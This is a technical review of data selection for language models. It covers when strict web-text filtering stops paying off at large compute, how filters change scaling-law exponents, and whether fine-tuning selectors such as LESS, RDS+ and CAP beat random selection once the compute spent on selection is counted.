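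For the one-billion-parameter model, the crossing came after about one pass through the 670-million-token pool (roughly 0.7 billion tokens), three passes through a 2-billion-token pool (6 billion) and ten through a 10-billion-token pool (100 billion). With a pool 15 times larger, training had to run about 150 times longer to reach the crossing.

Larger models needed fewer passes over the data to reach a crossing. An 80-million-parameter model reached one on the smallest pool but not on the largest. Longer training can't always make up for a small model, because the loss can start to rise after about 100 passes, even with tuned weight decay.

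To project the crossing for the full 240-trillion-token pool, Mohri and colleagues had to decide how a large run would divide its compute. In one version they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, and in the other four passes through the pool. They found the pool size that matched each assumption at each model size, fitted a power law from pool size to compute, and extended it. Both versions gave about 10³⁰ FLOPs. By the 6ND rule, however, that budget describes two very different runs:

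| Assumption | Parameters | Training tokens | Passes through the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens per parameter | 17 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 42 |
| Four passes | 174 trillion | 960 trillion | 4 |

#### How far to trust the projection

The extrapolation reaches 10³⁰ FLOPs, more than a billion times the compute at the crossing for the one-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens (about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs). Each power law fits its points almost perfectly, but it has at most one point per model size, and some of the crossings used are themselves extrapolated from runs that stopped early. The pool has to be 24,000 times larger than the largest one tested, so an error of 0.2 in the exponent would change the answer more than sevenfold.

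The comparison also holds model size fixed. A developer with filtered text could spend the same compute on a larger model instead of a longer run, which might raise the compute level at which filtering stops helping.

Small samples contain few duplicates, while the full pool contains many. Mohri and colleagues don't expect this difference to change their conclusion. But Chudnovsky and colleagues found that heavily repeated documents waste compute, and paraphrases may also act as repeats for larger models. The result is therefore a reason not to discard unusual or badly written pages, but it provides little evidence about whether to remove copies.

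Loss is a reasonable main measure for an experiment on pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he points out that it doesn't reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Mohri and colleagues also checked three easy benchmarks, PIQA, ARC-Easy and SocialIQA, and found roughly the same trends as in loss, but with much more noise. Nait Saada and colleagues had found cases in which filtering raised benchmark scores while making predictions of high-quality text worse, so a crossing in loss doesn't guarantee a crossing in ability.

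None of the models was a mixture of experts, although many large models now are. Mohri and colleagues warn that mixture-of-experts models may be less stable and need more care with data.

The five filters also cover only some ways of selecting data. They all come from one pipeline, and none repairs pages as Generative Curation does. More importantly, each filter either keeps a document or discards it. A developer could instead keep every document and train more often on the best ones, as in the mixtures that Liu and colleagues computed. The experiments show that discarding text eventually does more harm than good, but they don't show that sampling the whole web evenly is best.

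### How far away 10³⁰ FLOPs is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. The projected crossing is at 2,000 times that compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, compute would grow 2,000-fold in 4.7 years, or in 4.2 to 5.5 years across the interval. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, training runs would reach the crossing around 2030, but Epoch AI still listed no larger run more than a year after that release.

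Recent figures suggest it could take longer. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs each, including some that advanced the frontier (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). According to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, so pretraining used even less. The crossing is at 10,000 times 10²⁶ FLOPs, which would take almost six years to reach if compute grows fivefold each year.

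Growth in compute may also slow. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, a trend that may end around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about threefold a year instead of fivefold, and a 2,000-fold increase would take seven years. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips. Either way, the projection is no reason to stop filtering now.

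### Exponent or coefficient

The projection applies when good text has run out. Whether a filter's advantage lasts while fresh text is still plentiful depends on which part of the scaling law the filter changes.

In the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, limited data adds B/D^β to the loss. A filter that lowers only the coefficient B acts like a fixed multiple of the data, at any scale. If it changes the exponent β, the multiple grows or shrinks as D increases. Take three made-up datasets, with D in billions of tokens:

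- Unfiltered: 1/D^0.30
- Filter X: 0.8/D^0.30
- Filter Y: 0.7/D^0.26

| Training tokens | Unfiltered | Filter X | Filter Y | Data multiplier, X | Data multiplier, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.700 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 100 billion | 0.251 | 0.201 | 0.211 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 trillion | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.064 | 2.1 | 0.96 |

The data multiplier is the number of unfiltered tokens that one filtered token replaces. Filter X always has a multiplier of about two, but its advantage in loss shrinks from 0.2 to 0.013 because there is less loss left to remove. Filter Y is better than no filtering at a billion tokens but worse at 10 trillion, even though no data is repeated.

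#### Noise that changes only the coefficient

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, measured the effect of artificial noise. They took between 100 million and 10 billion tokens of C4, chose up to half of the documents, and replaced half the tokens in each with random ones. They then trained a small language model on each version for one epoch and fitted

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

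where Q is the share of documents left intact. In this formula, noise changes only the coefficient. The same formula fitted well across all three dataset sizes, which supports that assumption, although they tested only one size of language model. They also cite earlier work on machine translation in which moderate noise shifted the scaling curve without changing its exponent.

Subramanyam and colleagues found that γ and β were both about 0.40. The effect of noise on the amount of usable data depends on γ divided by β, so the effective amount of data is D × Q^1.01, and a dataset with half its documents corrupted is worth almost exactly half as much. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that models are surprisingly robust to noise because γ is less than one, but γ alone does not determine how much usable data is lost. The model learned nothing from the corrupted documents, but they did no further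 harm. Replacing them with the same number of clean tokens would double the effective data at any scale.

#### Real interventions

Real filters remove noise and also change which subjects and styles the text covers. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) fitted separate scaling laws to 23 datasets made from Common Crawl. Fourteen came from filters or deduplication, and nine contained text that a language model had rewritten. They trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, without repeating any text. They tested the models on held-out web text and on parts of the Pile.

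Both the exponents and the coefficients changed. Across a dozen of the filtered datasets, the exponent for data ranged from 0.18 to 0.25 and the exponent for model size from 0.34 to 0.43. Stricter filtering didn't steadily improve either exponent. When filters were applied in sequence, the exponent for model size rose after removing offensive pages, fell after removing badly formatted ones, fell again after removing pages with few incoming links, and rose after deduplication.

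A dataset with a better exponent also usually had a worse coefficient, as with the unfiltered text in the example above. Across the filtered datasets, the rank correlation was 0.96 between β and B and 0.88 between α and A. The fitted curves often crossed, so the best dataset at one budget was not the best at another. Ardalani and colleagues conclude that developers should compare datasets near the scale at which they will use them.

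Part of that correlation may come from the fitting, because if a curve has to pass through a cluster of measured losses, a slightly higher exponent forces a higher coefficient. The lowest possible loss, E, is also hard to estimate from small models. In 59% of the 299 combinations of training set and test set examined, the standard fit put E near zero, which can't be right for real text. This happened in 82% of combinations with fewer than 30 data points and 26% of those with more than 45.

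Ardalani and colleagues then refitted the curves with a penalty that pulled E towards a plausible value. This reduced the failures to 3.3%, and the differences between filters remained. That is good evidence that real interventions can change exponents, but the exact values are less trustworthy. For web text before deduplication, the constants printed for the standard fit predict a loss of about 10 for a one-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens. Guessing at random from the model's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would give 11.8, so either the constants are wrong or they describe something other than ordinary loss.

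This affects the study's most striking result, that removing exact duplicates discarded only 17% of the text but seemed to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 100. D4 reduced compute by about 20% on text already deduplicated with MinHash, so some difference between the two results is reasonable, but a hundredfold reduction needs confirmation from an actual large run.

### A twelvefold gain at small scale

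In September 2026, researchers published an experiment whose results seem to support the opposite conclusion. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the newest was Ultra-FineWeb, a heavily filtered web dataset. The researchers measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the newest dataset gave a compute multiplier of 12.0 over the oldest, while the newest model recipe gave 3.7.

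The researchers report a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or 15 times over six years, which is well below the product of the two multipliers, 44. The ranking of contributions also depends on the benchmark. The Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the Pile's patents, legal opinions and scientific papers don't help much with everyday multiple-choice questions.

The experiment measures the value of better text when there is more than enough of it. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the smallest dataset, has about 9 billion tokens, so no model had to repeat data. The experiment also did not include raw web text. OpenWebText was already filtered, so the twelvefold gain comes from replacing an old way of selecting text with a better one.

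The researchers doubt that data quality matters as much for large models as for small ones. They argue that large models can absorb a lot of mediocre text, while small ones have little capacity to spare. They also argue that strict filters force long runs to repeat their data dozens of times. Finally, they think the experiment undervalues improvements to models, because many of these mainly make very large runs possible.

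Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with a made-up example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If gains from models grow with scale and gains from filtering shrink, the order of 12.0 and 3.7 could reverse at the frontier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises both the possibility that much of the field's progress in efficiency came from better data and the possibility that much of it came from a few changes that help at large scale.

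### Reconciling the results

The results differ mainly because of how much filtered text is available for the size of the model. The table takes DCLM's 3.8-trillion-token training set, the 13% of its pool that passes the simple cleaning rules, and the whole pool. It shows how much compute a run with 20 tokens per parameter needs to use up each one:

| Training text | Tokens | Compute for one pass | Compute for four passes |
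|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM training set | 3.8 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Text that passes the cleaning rules | 31 trillion | 3 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| Whole pool | 240 trillion | 2 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁹ |

At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a developer can be very selective without running out of text, so a twelvefold gain is possible. Near 10²⁶, a run has gone through DCLM's training set more than four times, and a looser filter starts to look better. The cleaned text lasts until well past 10²⁷. Only after that does repetition become a strong reason to use raw web text, which is consistent with a crossing somewhere near 10³⁰. Developers who train small models for much longer than 20 tokens per parameter will use up the good text with less compute, but a small model also gains less from the remaining text.

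The same reasoning explains why Fang and colleagues could do better with ten passes through filtered text than with one pass through a larger set. Their largest model had two distinct filtered tokens per parameter. Mohri and colleagues gave a one-billion-parameter model a similar amount, 1.3 filtered tokens per parameter, and found that training on the unfiltered pool worked better only after about ten passes through the pool.

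The changing exponents show that repetition isn't the only reason to loosen a filter. Mizrahi and colleagues never repeated any text and still found that looser filters worked better for larger runs. If their formula for Nemotron-CC is extrapolated, it keeps all the text at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. For DCLM's web text, this happens at about 10³⁰ FLOPs. The second figure matches the projection from Mohri and colleagues, but partly by coincidence, because the DCLM text had already passed the cleaning rules. The gap between the two figures is a better guide than this match to how uncertain such extrapolations are.

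A developer can test a particular filter without relying on any of them. Suppose the developer plans to train a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and is choosing between 20 trillion tokens of lightly cleaned text and the best 2 trillion. Dividing everything by 200 gives a 500-million-parameter model, a run of 75 billion tokens, and datasets of 100 billion and 10 billion tokens. The developer trains a model on each dataset, then repeats the test with a model and datasets four times larger. If the filter's compute multiplier falls between the two tests, the next test should include a looser filter, even if the strict one still beats light cleaning.

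## Selecting data for fine-tuning and counting the cost

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, often pairs of instructions and responses. Selecting data is easier here than in pretraining. Developers usually know what they want the model to do and have a few sample questions from the target task. They also have the model, so they can measure how it responds to each candidate example without relying on a proxy. The pools are small too. Several studies use one with about 270,000 examples and 95.7 million tokens, or one token for every 2.5 million in the DCLM pool. Running a 7-billion-parameter model over every example is practical at that size, but running it over the whole DCLM pool would take nearly five times the compute that trained Llama 3 8B.

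*LIMA* (2023) popularized the idea that a tiny training set can be enough. It reports that a strong pretrained model gave competitive responses to a wide range of prompts after fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully curated examples. It also reports that the curation took a lot of effort and would be hard to scale, and that the model was less robust than commercial ones. Because people chose the examples, the result doesn't show that a program can find such a set in a large pool. More recently, Dong and colleagues used their overlap-correcting method to select 1–2% of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions. Fine-tuning on the selected examples matched or beat fine-tuning on the full set in seven of nine comparisons, though Alpaca is noisy and repetitive, which makes it easier for a small subset to win.

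### How LESS works

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, used gradients to automate the choice:

1. Fine-tune the model for four epochs on a random 5% of the pool and save a checkpoint after each epoch. This warm-up uses LoRA, which freezes the model's parameters and trains a small number of added ones.
2. At each checkpoint, compute every candidate's gradient for the added parameters and rescale it as the optimiser would.
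3. Compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers using random signs, much as OPUS does.
4. Do the same for a few examples from each part of the target task, without the optimiser's rescaling, and average the gradients within each part.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between each candidate and each part of the target, and add up the results over the four checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate. A candidate's score is its highest total for any part.
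6. Train the final model on the 5% of candidates with the highest scores.

LESS resembles TracIn, but replaces the dot product with cosine similarity to avoid favoring short responses. An example's gradient is an average over the tokens in its response, and shorter responses tend to have larger gradients. Suppose the target gradient is (1, 0), a short response has a gradient of (4, 3) and a long one has (1, 0). The dot product is 4 for the short response and 1 for the long one, even though the long one's gradient points in the same direction as the target. The cosine similarities are 0.8 and 1, so the long response ranks higher.

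The warm-up is essential. When Xia and colleagues used gradients from the original Llama 2 7B, average accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 46.0% for random selection and 49.3% with the warm-up. The averages below cover MMLU, a set of hard reasoning tasks called BBH, and TyDiQA, which asks questions about passages in nine languages:

| Model trained | All data | Random 5% | 5% chosen with the same model | 5% chosen with Llama 2 7B |
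|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.6 | 46.0 | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 | 54.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0 | 57.1 | 59.4 | 59.4 |

The best-known result in 2024 was that fine-tuning on 5% of the data, selected by LESS, often beat fine-tuning on all of it. When LESS used each model to select that model's own data, the 5% did better in five of nine combinations of model and task, including all three for Mistral 7B. But for Mistral 7B, a random 5% also did as well as the full set on average, so the extra data didn't help. LESS beat random selection by about two to three points for each model.

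LESS also seemed to find examples that needed similar skills. For a Bengali question about a passage, two simpler methods chose Bengali examples from unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS chose an English question about a passage.

### Tests against random choice

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested selectors on a much larger pool of 5.8 million examples. Their own method, RDS+, runs the model over each example and takes a weighted average of the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model's last layer produces for each token. Later tokens get more weight because their hidden states reflect more of the text. With three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. RDS+ then cycles through the target examples, each time selecting the remaining candidate most similar to the current target.

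The table gives average scores on seven tasks. In the first two columns, each task had its own model and its own 10,000 examples. In the last, one model trained on 326,000 examples for all seven tasks:

| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
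| Mid-range perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD (how little the instruction helps to predict the response) | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Embeddings from NV-Embed | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Embeddings from GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Only GTR and RDS+ beat balanced random selection in the last column. Several methods did worse with the larger pool, perhaps because it contains more bad examples that a misleading score can rank highly. Ivison and colleagues did not run LESS on the larger pool because the gradients would have taken too much compute.

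Most of RDS+'s lead over LESS on the smaller pool comes from a programming test with only 148 problems. Without that test, RDS+ averages 48.9 and LESS 48.4. Xia and colleagues had also tested a method based on hidden states, which did worse than random selection. Their method used only the last token, but that can't fully explain the result, because a last-token version scored 45.4 in Ivison and colleagues' tests, still above LESS. The ranking of selectors therefore seems to depend on the pool, the tasks and the rule for choosing examples.

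RDS+ takes a lot of compute relative to training when the selected set is small. Ivison and colleagues estimate that scoring the pool takes a third as much compute as training on all of it for two epochs. That is enough to train the model on 1.9 million random examples, so it is hard to justify for a selected set of 10,000. Once the selected set reached about 326,000 examples, RDS+ beat balanced random selection at the same total compute. At that size it scored 50.9, compared with 50.8 for training on the whole pool, and selection and training together took about 39% of the full run's compute.

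RDS+ also worked without examples from the test tasks, but not reliably. With Arena Hard, a collection of difficult user requests, as the target, RDS+ averaged 50.4 on the pool above. On a second pool with a newer model, it averaged 67.3, below the 74.7 for balanced random selection and the 76.1 for RDS+ with target examples from the test tasks.

Other studies also found random selection hard to beat. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) reports that popular selectors often failed to beat it consistently across datasets and benchmarks, and that selection could take more compute than fine-tuning on the full dataset. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) reports that several methods did worse than random selection on BBH when the pool had a million examples.

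*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most controlled comparison. It separates how a selector represents examples from how it chooses among them, and covers selected sets of 500 to 10,000 examples. When all representations were used with the same selection rule, LESS's gradients gave the lowest loss on the target examples in all five tasks and the best accuracy in three. Random selection was often weaker for small sets but became more competitive as the sets grew. These patterns did not hold consistently with a different pool, and in some settings even the best selectors did not improve on the original model.

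Nayak and colleagues also found that a lower target loss did not guarantee higher accuracy. They ranked the pool by similarity to the target and trained on 500 examples from the closest tenth. Examples chosen with ordinary embeddings gave higher accuracy than those chosen with LESS's gradients on four of the five tasks, despite a higher loss.

They also prove an upper limit on how much the best-matched set can gain over random selection. The part of this limit that depends most on B, the number of selected examples, shrinks in proportion to B^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. With LESS's 8,192 dimensions, increasing B from 500 to 10,000 lowers this part by only 0.04%, so the formula can't explain why the gap closed so quickly unless the data effectively has far fewer dimensions. A simpler explanation is that a larger selection has to include less suitable examples, until it includes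 the whole pool and no longer differs from a random selection of the same size.

*On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) reports a test in which selection helped. Training on 70,000 examples, chosen from 2 million by a method using compressed hidden states, gave a score 0.71 points higher than training on the full set. The same method beat RDS+ by 1.36 points, so RDS+ was about 0.65 points worse than using all the data.

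### Comparing a model's own answer with the reference

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay*, choose examples using what the model can already do. Their method, CAP, compares the reference response with the model's own response to the same instruction:

1. Have the model write a response of up to 48 tokens.
2. Run the model on the instruction with each response, and measure how much the hidden states differ at every layer.
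3. Average the differences over the first third of the layers and over the last third.
4. Fit a line that predicts the late difference from the early one across the pool.
5. Select the examples whose late difference is furthest above the prediction.

Wang and colleagues argue that early differences mostly reflect style and format, while late ones also reflect knowledge that the model can't yet use in its answers. Suppose the line predicts a late difference of 0.05 + 0.8 × the early difference, and the score is the actual late difference minus that prediction. A useful example with an early difference of 0.10 and a late one of 0.30 scores 0.30 − 0.13 = 0.17. Random text with an early difference of 0.50 and a late one of 0.42 has a larger late difference but scores only 0.42 − 0.45 = −0.03. When Wang and colleagues added junk to a clean pool, ranking by perplexity put the junk above all the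 clean examples, while ranking by CAP put it below 99.7% of them.

They fine-tuned Marin's 8-billion-parameter base model separately for mathematics, code and science, with a pool of 80,000 examples for each:

| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1 | 30.5 | 32.6 | 41.4 |
| Random, 8,000 | 69.4 | 30.5 | 38.2 | 46.0 |
| LESS, 8,000 | 70.8 | 35.4 | 38.4 | 48.2 |
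| CAP, 8,000 | 76.0 | 35.4 | 39.1 | 50.2 |
| All 80,000 | 72.5 | 43.3 | 39.8 | 51.9 |

CAP's clearest success is in mathematics, where fine-tuning on the tenth of the pool it selected gave better results than fine-tuning on all of it. On average, though, the full pool still gave scores 1.7 points higher, mostly because of code. The code test has only 164 problems, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. With just 1,000 examples, CAP did worse than random selection in mathematics.

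### The break-even condition

Most of these results are matched-training comparisons. A developer deciding whether to run a selector needs a total-budget comparison.

Luo and colleagues give a condition for selection to take less compute than training on the whole pool. Let F be the compute for the full run, a the share of its training tokens that the selected run processes, and s the compute for selection divided by F. The total for the selected run is aF + sF, which is less than F if

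s < 1 − a

If the developer keeps 20% of the examples and trains for the same number of epochs, selection saves compute only if it uses less than 80% as much as the full run. If selection uses half as much compute as the full run (s = 0.5), the total is 0.7 of a full run. With s = 0.9, the total is 1.1, so training on everything would take less compute. Training on the 20% for three epochs, when the full run would have had one, raises the training compute, a, from 0.2 to 0.6 of a full run and lowers the limit on s from 0.8 to 0.4.

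Meeting the condition shows only that the procedure takes less compute than the full run. A random subset always meets it, because choosing at random takes almost no compute, but the resulting model may be poor. A useful selector also has to beat the other ways of spending the same total. In this made-up example, the selector meets the condition and still isn't worth using:

| Data | Selection | Training | Total | Accuracy |
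|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| Selected 20% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 64% |
| Random 70% | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 65% |
| All | 0 | 1 | 1 | 66% |

A model trained on the selected data scores four points higher than one trained on the same amount of random data, but using the same total compute to train on more random data gives a better model. If selection took only 0.1 of the compute of a full run, the right comparison would be a model trained on a random 30% of the data. That model would probably score below 64%, so selection would be worth using.

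CAP's results leave open whether its selection beats random selection when both use the same total compute. If instructions average 100 tokens and responses 400, CAP's three short passes over each candidate take about 30% of the compute of a one-epoch run on the full pool. Selecting a tenth of the pool and training on it would then take about 40% in total, well below the compute of a full run. A fair comparison would be with a model trained on 32,000 random examples, but Wang and colleagues' main comparisons give every method the same number of examples.

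### Cheap selectors against expensive ones

In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) fine-tuned more than 600 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and counted the compute used for both selection and training. They kept between 2.5% and 100% of the 95.7-million-token pool and trained for one epoch. The simplest selector was BM25, a search-engine formula that counts words shared with the target examples. The others used embeddings from a 220-million-parameter model, perplexity, or LESS.

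Perplexity and LESS always used a 7-billion-parameter model to select the data. Dividing Yin and Rush's estimates for selection by the compute for a full run gives the value of s for each model size:

| Selector | Training 7B | Training 13B | Training 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Embeddings | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Perplexity | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| LESS | 1.84 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

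For a 20% subset, LESS does not meet the break-even condition at the two smaller sizes but meets it at 70 billion parameters. The figure of 1.84 comes from measured running times. Ivison and colleagues count operations instead and estimate that computing LESS's gradients takes as much compute as training on the pool for three epochs.

When every method had the same training compute, LESS did best and perplexity came closest to it. When total compute, including selection, was held equal instead, BM25 and embeddings generally gave better models at 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, because they need less compute to select data. Perplexity mostly did worse than these two, even though it meets the break-even condition for a 20% subset at both sizes.

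The methods that use the most compute became competitive only at 70 billion parameters. From curves fitted to the smaller models, Yin and Rush estimate that selecting data by perplexity is worth the compute when the trained model is about five times as large as the model that selects the data, and that gradient methods are worth it at about ten times. The experiments at 70 billion parameters support the second ratio, but both are rough. The curves assume that every method reaches the same final performance, which rules out a selected subset beating the full set. Training for more epochs would make selection a smaller share of total compute and lower the ratios.

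A developer can also spread the compute that LESS requires over several tasks, because LESS can compare the same stored gradients with a new target in under a minute. When Yin and Rush fine-tuned separate 7-billion-parameter models for different tasks, LESS matched the best alternatives on MMLU at 10 tasks and beat them at 20. With 13-billion-parameter models, LESS matched them at 5 tasks and beat them at 10.

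Dividing the shares in the table by the number of tasks suggests a stricter limit than the break-even condition. Selection takes 0.18 of a full run for each 7-billion-parameter model at 10 tasks, 0.20 for the 13-billion-parameter model at 5 tasks, and 0.17 for the 70-billion-parameter model at one task. On MMLU, then, LESS became competitive when selection took about a fifth of the compute of a full run, although the break-even condition for a 5% subset allows 95%. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, LESS became competitive at about 0.4 to 0.5 of a full run.

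### Reusing selection scores

What the selector stores determines how much a developer can reuse. Luo and colleagues point out that a developer can reuse document embeddings for any model or target as long as the pool stays the same, and quality scores for many models as long as the developer still wants the same kind of quality. Stored gradients depend more on the model that produced them. Even so, Xia and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to select useful data for a larger model and for one from another family, and Nayak and colleagues found that models with only 135 million parameters could select examples for larger ones.

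Gradients also go out of date as the model trains, which can change the selected set substantially even when the overall ranking changes little. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment in which the ranking from gradients stored after the warm-up had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking from fresh gradients 40 training steps later. But the top tenth of the old ranking missed 10–22% of the examples that fresh gradients would have put there.

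LESS works well for a developer with one pool and many targets. For one target and many pools, Yang and colleagues propose training the warm-up model on the target examples instead of on part of the pool. They score each candidate by how much its loss falls during the warm-up, divided by its loss at the first checkpoint. A fall from 2.0 to 1.5 scores 0.25. The developer can reuse the warm-up for new pools, and scoring needs no gradients. In their tests, the method used 69% fewer GPU-hours than LESS and produced competitive results. It also avoids the instability that comes from choosing a different warm-up sample.

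Reusing the final subset is riskier because the best subset can change with the compute budget. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) proposes choosing the examples and their number together for a given amount of compute. A developer who saves the scores as well as the selected examples can at least change the threshold later.

### The same rule in pretraining

A pretraining pool is usually much larger than the run, so the realistic alternative to selection is to spend the whole budget on unselected text. Suppose selection takes a share c of the total budget, and a matched-training comparison gives a compute multiplier of m. The remaining compute is worth m(1 − c) times the budget, so selection improves the model if

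c < 1 − 1/m

With a multiplier of 2, selection can use up to half the compute budget. D4's multiplier of 1.25 allows 20%, and its embeddings took about 5%. MATES used 11.5% of its compute for selection at one billion parameters, so it needed a multiplier of at least 1.13. This condition compares performance as well as compute, but only if the multiplier holds for the planned model size and target. If the multiplier falls from 2 to 1.2 as the model grows, the limit on selection falls from 50% of the budget to 17%.
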